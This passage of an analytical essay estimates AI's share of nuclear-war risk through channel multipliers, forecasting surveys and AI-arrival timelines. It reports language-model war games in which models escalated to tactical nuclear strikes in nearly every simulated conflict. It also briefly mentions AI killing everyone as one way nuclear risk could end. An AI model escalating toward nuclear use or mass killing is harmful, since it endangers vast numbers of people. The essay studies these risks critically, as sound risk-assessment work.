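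The modeller's errors may also be related. Suppose each of AI's four effects in the example is equally likely to be zero or twice as large as shown. If the effects are independent, the chance that all four are zero is only one in sixteen, as is the chance that all four are doubled, so most outcomes fall in between. But all four might depend on how far armed forces come to rely on AI, in which case AI's share is equally likely to be zero or 43%. The central estimate is almost unchanged, but it is much less informative.

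The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout the command system and beyond could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive, which would connect several channels in this way. The American procedure relies on two types of sensor because they are unlikely to fail together. If each wrongly reports an attack once in a thousand checks, independently, both do so once in a million. If similar AI software interprets both, and even 1% of one sensor's false reports are repeated by the other because of the same software mistake, both are wrong together about once in 100,000 checks, ten times as often.

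### Numbers without data

The strongest objection to this method is that nobody has measured any of the multipliers. A table with seven invented inputs and a total of 0.137% contains no more evidence than a guess of "about a quarter", though it looks more scientific. Modellers also tend to adjust the inputs one by one until the total looks reasonable, in which case the total is itself a guess and the inputs add no support for it.

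Modellers reply that people can at least dispute explicit inputs one at a time. Barrett and colleagues thought checking and revising particular assumptions would be more productive than arguing about whether the total seemed right. For example, their own model takes the rate of nuclear terrorism from the Lugar survey and multiplies it by 0.79, which mistakes the 79% of respondents who thought terrorists the more likely attackers for terrorism's share of the risk. Readers can find this mistake because the model states the input, and they can also see that it hardly affects the result. In the median result, the yearly chance that a false alarm of the usual kinds reaches national leaders is about 1%, while the chance that nuclear terrorism produces such an alarm is only 0.06%.

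Nobody could make a similar correction to a forecaster's single answer of 5%. The exchange between Samotsvety and Scoblic about a strike on London had the same advantage, because it showed they disagreed mostly about whether a nuclear war would stay limited.

This reply is a convincing defence of the method, but it doesn't make the total more reliable. Readers can dispute only the inputs they see, and the model implicitly gives a probability of zero to any channel that nobody thought of. At present, models are probably most useful for finding out which disagreements matter. In the example, two people who disagree about deliberate escalation should spend their time on that and not on accidents.

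### What evidence could inform a multiplier

Records of false alarms are the most obvious source of evidence, but they would take a long time to show an effect from AI. The number of display conferences varied almost sixfold between 1977 and 1983, before modern AI, so a 50% increase could easily go unnoticed. Threat assessment conferences are more serious and much rarer, with six over seven years. That rate implies about nine per decade, and a multiplier of 1.5 would raise this to about 13. But even if AI has no effect, there is roughly a one in ten chance of 13 or more in a decade.

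Outsiders don't have the data. As of 2013, NORAD, the North American command that runs these conferences, had not released false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. The effect of AI would also be hard to separate from the effects of other changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the United States is replacing or modernising nearly every component of its strategic nuclear forces, so a change in the number of alarms could come from new sensors or computers.

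Researchers could learn more from past incidents by testing AI on them. In 1960, a new American radar system reported with "99.9 percent certainty" that Soviet missiles were coming, but it had detected the rising moon. Officers dismissed the warning partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. An AI system trained on radar data might recognise the moon at once, but it might also lack the political context that reassured the officers. In 2013, during a crisis over Syria, Russian radar detected two missiles over the Mediterranean, and Israel quickly explained that they were part of a defence test. Better software for reading radar would have made little difference there, because the missiles were real. Reviewing Baum and colleagues' 60 incidents this way could show how many of them AI would have prevented, worsened or left unchanged, although the result would depend on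 which incidents became public.

Experiments with trained crews could help estimate the chance that a false alarm moves up to the next stage. The Irregular Warfare Center describes a hypothetical official whose AI system reports a 94% probability of a launch, and who has no way to reconstruct its reasoning. In 1983, by contrast, Stanislav Petrov knew how his satellite system worked and how it could fail. Researchers could give the same false alarms to crews with and without an opaque AI system and compare how often they passed them on. The ratio of the two rates would be a multiplier for that step, at least under exercise conditions, where no lives are at stake.

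War games played by language models produce a lot of data, but they don't measure how much AI changes the probability of nuclear war. *AI Models Escalate to Nuclear Use in 95% of War Simulations*, by Uncrowned Guard, describes games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in which nearly every conflict included at least one tactical nuclear strike. Critics said that the scoring may have rewarded escalation. Even with perfect scoring, the 95% couldn't be used as a multiplier, because it describes what models do when they are in charge, and there is no matching figure for human leaders in the same game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of situations, including arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, but it has the same limitation because it tests only models.

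To estimate a multiplier, researchers need games in which people make the decisions, some with an AI adviser and some without. If players used nuclear weapons in 10% of games without the adviser and 12% with it, the multiplier for that step would be 1.2, the value for deliberate escalation in the example. Researchers would need nearly 4,000 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level. They can run that many games cheaply with language models, but they can't run that many with experienced officials.

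## How the estimates depend on when advanced AI arrives

The channel-by-channel models compare a year in which armed forces have advanced AI with a year in which they don't. Most forecasts cover decades, and advanced AI might exist for only part of that time. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous advanced AI would be and still attribute very different shares of the risk to it if one expects it in 2030 and the other in 2060.

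### A lasting increase in risk

Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is constant until advanced AI arrives, then rises by half and stays there. If AI arrives at the start of 2030, the 74 years from the start of 2026 to the start of 2100 include four years at the ordinary risk and 70 at 1.5 times that risk. The total equals 4 + 70 × 1.5, or 109 years of ordinary risk, compared with 74 without AI. AI's share of the total is (109 − 74)/109, or 32%. The same steps give the other rows.

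| Period | AI arrives | Years before AI | Years with AI | Total, in years of ordinary risk | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2100 | 2030 | 4 | 70 | 109 | 32% |
| 2026 to 2100 | 2060 | 34 | 40 | 94 | 21% |
| 2026 to 2045 | 2030 | 4 | 15 | 26.5 | 28% |
| 2026 to 2045 | 2050 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0% |

In general, if AI multiplies the yearly risk by m and exists for a fraction d of the period,

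share = (m − 1)d / (1 + (m − 1)d).

With a multiplier of 1.5, the share can't exceed one third, even if AI is there from the first day.

A forecaster who is unsure when AI will arrive should average d over all the dates they consider possible, because using only the median date can be misleading. Someone with a median of 2050 may still see a one in four chance that AI arrives by 2039, in which case AI's share of the risk up to 2045 is not zero.

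The table adds up yearly risks, which is accurate only when they are small. At 0.1% a year, the exact share to 2100 for arrival in 2030 is 31%, close to the table's 32%. At 1% a year, the exact share is only 21%, because a war would then have a good chance of happening by 2100 anyway.

### A dangerous transition

Suppose the ordinary risk of nuclear war is 0.1% a year, AI makes it five times as high for ten years, and the risk then falls to zero. The transition contributes 5 percentage points (10 × 0.5%) no matter when it begins.

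| AI arrives | Risk before AI | Risk in the transition | Total to 2100 | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.4% | none | 7.4% | 0% |
| 2030 | 0.4% | 5% | 5.4% | −37% |
| 2050 | 2.4% | 5% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 2060 | 3.4% | 5% | 8.4% | 12% |

These totals are also simple sums. The exact figures are 7.1% without AI, 5.3% if it arrives in 2030 and 8.1% if it arrives in 2060, so the direction of the effect is the same as with the sums.

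Early AI lowers the total risk of nuclear war by 2100 because more safe years follow it. The ten-year transition adds 4 percentage points to the risk those years would have had without AI, and each later year before 2100 lowers the total by 0.1 points, so at least 40 safe years are needed to offset the transition. Someone who accepts this pattern would expect a delay in AI from 2030 to 2060 to raise the risk by 3 points, unless the delay also made the transition safer.

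The result depends heavily on the level of risk after AI arrives. If AI arrives in 2030 and the later risk is half the ordinary level instead of zero, the total is 8.4% and AI's share is 12%. AI reduces the total only if the later risk falls below about a third of the ordinary level.

A negative share isn't necessarily good news either. Nuclear war could become impossible because countries made a lasting peace, because one country disarmed all the others by force, or because AI killed everyone.

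### Who has argued for these patterns

Both patterns are assumptions, and the support for them is uneven.

The assumption that the yearly risk is constant before advanced AI arrives has the most support. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* argues that the total risk keeps growing as long as nuclear weapons exist, even if the yearly risk stays low. The 2022 tournament's forecasts also imply a nearly constant yearly risk.

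Nobody seems to have defended the round figure of a permanent 50% increase. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* argues that AI is changing how global risks emerge and interact as it enters areas such as military decision-making. That argument is consistent with a lasting change, but it doesn't indicate how large the change would be or how long it would last.

The best support for the idea that the risk is highest during the transition to advanced AI comes from RAND's 2017 workshops, where participants expected the danger to peak soon after each advance and then fall, though not to zero. The scenario closest to a fall to zero is one that Geist and Lohn set aside, in which superhuman machines either save humanity or destroy it.

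In October 2025, the Metaculus page for will_aldred's question on deterrence also showed a forecast for the date of the first offensive nuclear detonation, assuming at least one by 2100. The median of 23 forecasters was November 2035. If the risk were a constant 1.2% a year, which matches the site's 25% chance of nuclear use by 2050, the median would be about 2055. The earlier date suggests that these forecasters expected the danger to come early. Metaculus users at the time also expected general AI in the early 2030s.

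But AI is probably not the reason. The forecasters put a quarter of the probability in the three years before November 2028, a quarter in the next seven years and a quarter in the 19 years after that. The yearly risk falls steadily from the start, with no rise around when AI is expected to arrive. Worry about the war in Ukraine and other current conflicts would produce the same pattern.

### Current AI timelines

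Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

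People often quote the 2050 date without mentioning the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. If there is a one in five chance that it doesn't, AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by about 2057.

The panel may also be underestimating the pace of AI progress. It predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

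The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much earlier dates for a different milestone, the "Automated Coder". This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group separately forecasts when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI.

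In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. Its simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would come in the spring of 2028. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, is less confident than the group's full model and gives a 60% chance of reaching it by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down.

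Metaculus users' forecasts fall in between. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) asks about a single system that passes several tests, including a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, according to Manifold's copy of the rules. The median forecast was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 in October 2025, when the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045. It was September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in late July, according to Metaculus' own list of questions.

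80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had come to expect AGI sooner in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

AI could start to affect nuclear risk before or after any of these milestones. Wehsener and colleagues asked about neural networks in NC3 before 2028, well before most forecasters expect AGI, and such a network could cause a false warning. An Automated Coder would probably matter most for cyberattacks. AI that finds submarines also needs sensors, which take years to build. If AGI arrives in 2030 but armed forces need ten more years to put it to use, AI's share in the lasting-increase model falls from 28% to 12% for the period to 2045, but only from 32% to 29% for the period to 2100.

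### What people believed in 2022 and 2024

The tournament's nuclear forecasts date from a time when most participants thought AGI was far away. Hadshar reports these median probabilities that Nick Bostrom, as judge, would affirm that AGI exists:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
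| AI experts (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Even these beliefs were unstable. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of only 13% for AGI by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI to be a full substitute for human labour. Forecasters outside the tournament expected AGI sooner. On the day tournament forecasts closed in October 2022, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. Three months later, Samotsvety, the group in the dispute over London, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, though it used yet another definition.

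The superforecasters' dates for AGI help explain why their yearly nuclear risk barely rises before 2050. Averaged over 2030 to 2050, their probability that AGI would already exist was about 11%. If they had believed that AGI raises the nuclear risk by half, this would have raised the yearly risk by only 5%, from 0.063% to 0.066%. Their forecasts imply 0.067%, so the small rise before 2050 is not evidence that they thought AI harmless. After 2050, the same belief would have raised the yearly risk to about 0.078%, but their forecasts imply 0.045%. The later years are therefore better evidence of how they thought AI would affect the risk.

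Less is known about the 2024 survey, because Williams and colleagues did not ask participants when they expected advanced AI. The closest available Metaculus forecast, from December 2024, put the arrival of general AI at January 2032, with a 75% chance by April 2043. A nuclear expert who shared that view would have expected general AI to exist for most of the period to 2045, while one who agreed with the superforecasters of 2022 would not have expected it by 2045.

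### The effect of the horizon

The next table applies the lasting 50% increase in nuclear risk to three sets of AI timelines. The calculation starts in 2026 and assumes that the probability that advanced AI has arrived rises evenly between the published dates. The shares are inferences, since none of these forecasters said that AI would raise the risk by 50%.

| AI timelines | AI's share to 2030 | To 2045 | To 2100 |
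|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | under 1% | 3% | 15% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2% | 7% | 20% |
| Metaculus users, October 2025 | 8% | 20% | 25% to 28% |

Within each row, the beliefs stay the same and only the survey's end date changes. For the 2026 experts, AI's share is ten times higher with an end date of 2100 than with one of 2030. In the middle column, estimates from people who agree about the danger differ by a factor of nearly seven because they expect advanced AI at different times.

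If the transition to advanced AI is dangerous, whether AI raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war can depend on the period the forecast covers. If AI arrives in 2030, the risk by 2045 is 5.4%, compared with 1.9% without AI, so AI accounts for 65% of the risk. By 2100, AI's share is −37%, meaning that AI lowers the total risk. A forecaster with these beliefs could therefore say, without contradiction, that AI causes most of the risk in a survey about the period to 2045 and that AI reduces the risk in a survey about the period to 2100.

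A longer horizon can also reduce AI's share of the risk when AI is always harmful. If the ordinary risk is 1% a year and AI raises it by half from 2030, AI's exact share is 26% to 2045 but 21% to 2100, because war becomes likely over the longer period even without AI. This matters much more for questions about any nuclear use, where yearly estimates are around 1%, than for questions about the death of a tenth of humanity.

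These differences affect how to read the 2024 survey, in which the median expert thought an agreement to restrict AI in NC3 would cut the risk to 2045 by 20%. If AI's share of that risk is 20%, which is a generous assumption, and the increase lasts, then AI's share to 2100 depends on which AI the expert had in mind. For the error-prone AI that already exists, a multiplier of only 1.25 gives a 20% share by 2045, and the share stays at 20% to 2100. For AGI arriving on the 2026 panel's timelines, it takes a multiplier of 2.7 to give 20% by 2045, and the share to 2100 is then 45%.

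I think most participants had existing AI in mind, because the survey's background note described the faults of current systems. If so, their answers are weak evidence about AGI and depend little on when it arrives.

The few published forecasts that assume AGI also vary with the period they cover. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who took the survey after the tournament put the probability of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070. AI experts gave 6% and 7%. The superforecasters apparently expected most of the danger to come long after AGI, while the AI experts expected most of it soon after.

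### Do people with shorter timelines expect more nuclear war?

If people think AI makes nuclear war more likely, those who expect advanced AI sooner should give higher nuclear forecasts. The tournament results appear to fit this pattern. Experts expected AGI earlier than superforecasters did, and nuclear experts put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, compared with the superforecasters' 4%.

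However, timelines can't explain a gap that large. The difference in timelines would make the experts' forecast to 2100 only about 6% higher than the superforecasters' with a multiplier of 1.5, and about 25% higher with a multiplier of 5. The nuclear experts' forecast for the period to 2030 was also twice the superforecasters', though both groups thought AGI very unlikely in that period. Most of the people who answered the AGI question were not among the nuclear experts.

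In 2024, Williams and colleagues examined which characteristics of participants were associated with higher forecasts of nuclear risk. Age and years of experience made no significant difference. Experts who thought deterrence was fragile or escalation very likely gave somewhat higher forecasts, but this could have been chance, and superforecasters showed the opposite pattern. The researchers also asked about disarmament and whether nuclear energy helps weapons spread, but they didn't ask about AI timelines, so nobody can check whether those mattered more.

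There is no good evidence that forecasters revised their nuclear estimates as AI advanced. The tournament's forecasts have not been updated since October 2022, and the 2024 survey asked different people about a different death toll, so the two are not directly comparable. Metaculus' forecast of nuclear catastrophe rose between 2022 and 2023, but it is unclear whether AI was the reason.

### The data that would settle it

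Adding a question about AI timelines to a survey like the 2024 one would be easy, but it probably wouldn't reveal how timelines affect nuclear forecasts, because the forecasts vary too much for other reasons. The middle half of experts' forecasts ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Suppose half of the experts expect advanced AI in 2030, half expect it after 2045, and all of them think it raises the risk by half. The first group's forecasts to 2045 would be about 40% higher than the second's. With this much variation, researchers would need roughly 1,300 experts, twelve times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller survey could therefore find no correlation even if timelines matter.

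It would be much more efficient to ask each person for two nuclear forecasts, one assuming that AGI arrives by 2030 and one assuming that it doesn't arrive before 2045. The differences between people would then mostly cancel out. The organisers would have to ask for causal effects only, since early AGI might also be a sign of a fierce arms race. They should have each forecast cover several dates, such as 2030, 2045 and 2100, to find out whether people expect a lasting increase in risk or a temporary one.

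METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (METR, 2025). Participants predicted how fast AI would progress and how it would affect society, given various hypothetical results in tests of AI's ability to do AI research. The same design could include a question about nuclear war, although the panel would also need nuclear specialists.

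To learn whether forecasts of nuclear war change as AI advances, researchers have to ask the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute already does this for forecasts about AI. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on its panel predicted AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If the institute also asked them for the probability of nuclear war each time, it could compare those who had raised their expectations of AI with those who hadn't. News about Ukraine or Taiwan would reach both groups, so a larger rise in the first group's nuclear estimates would be better evidence that the two forecasts are linked than any comparison between the 2022 and 2024 surveys.
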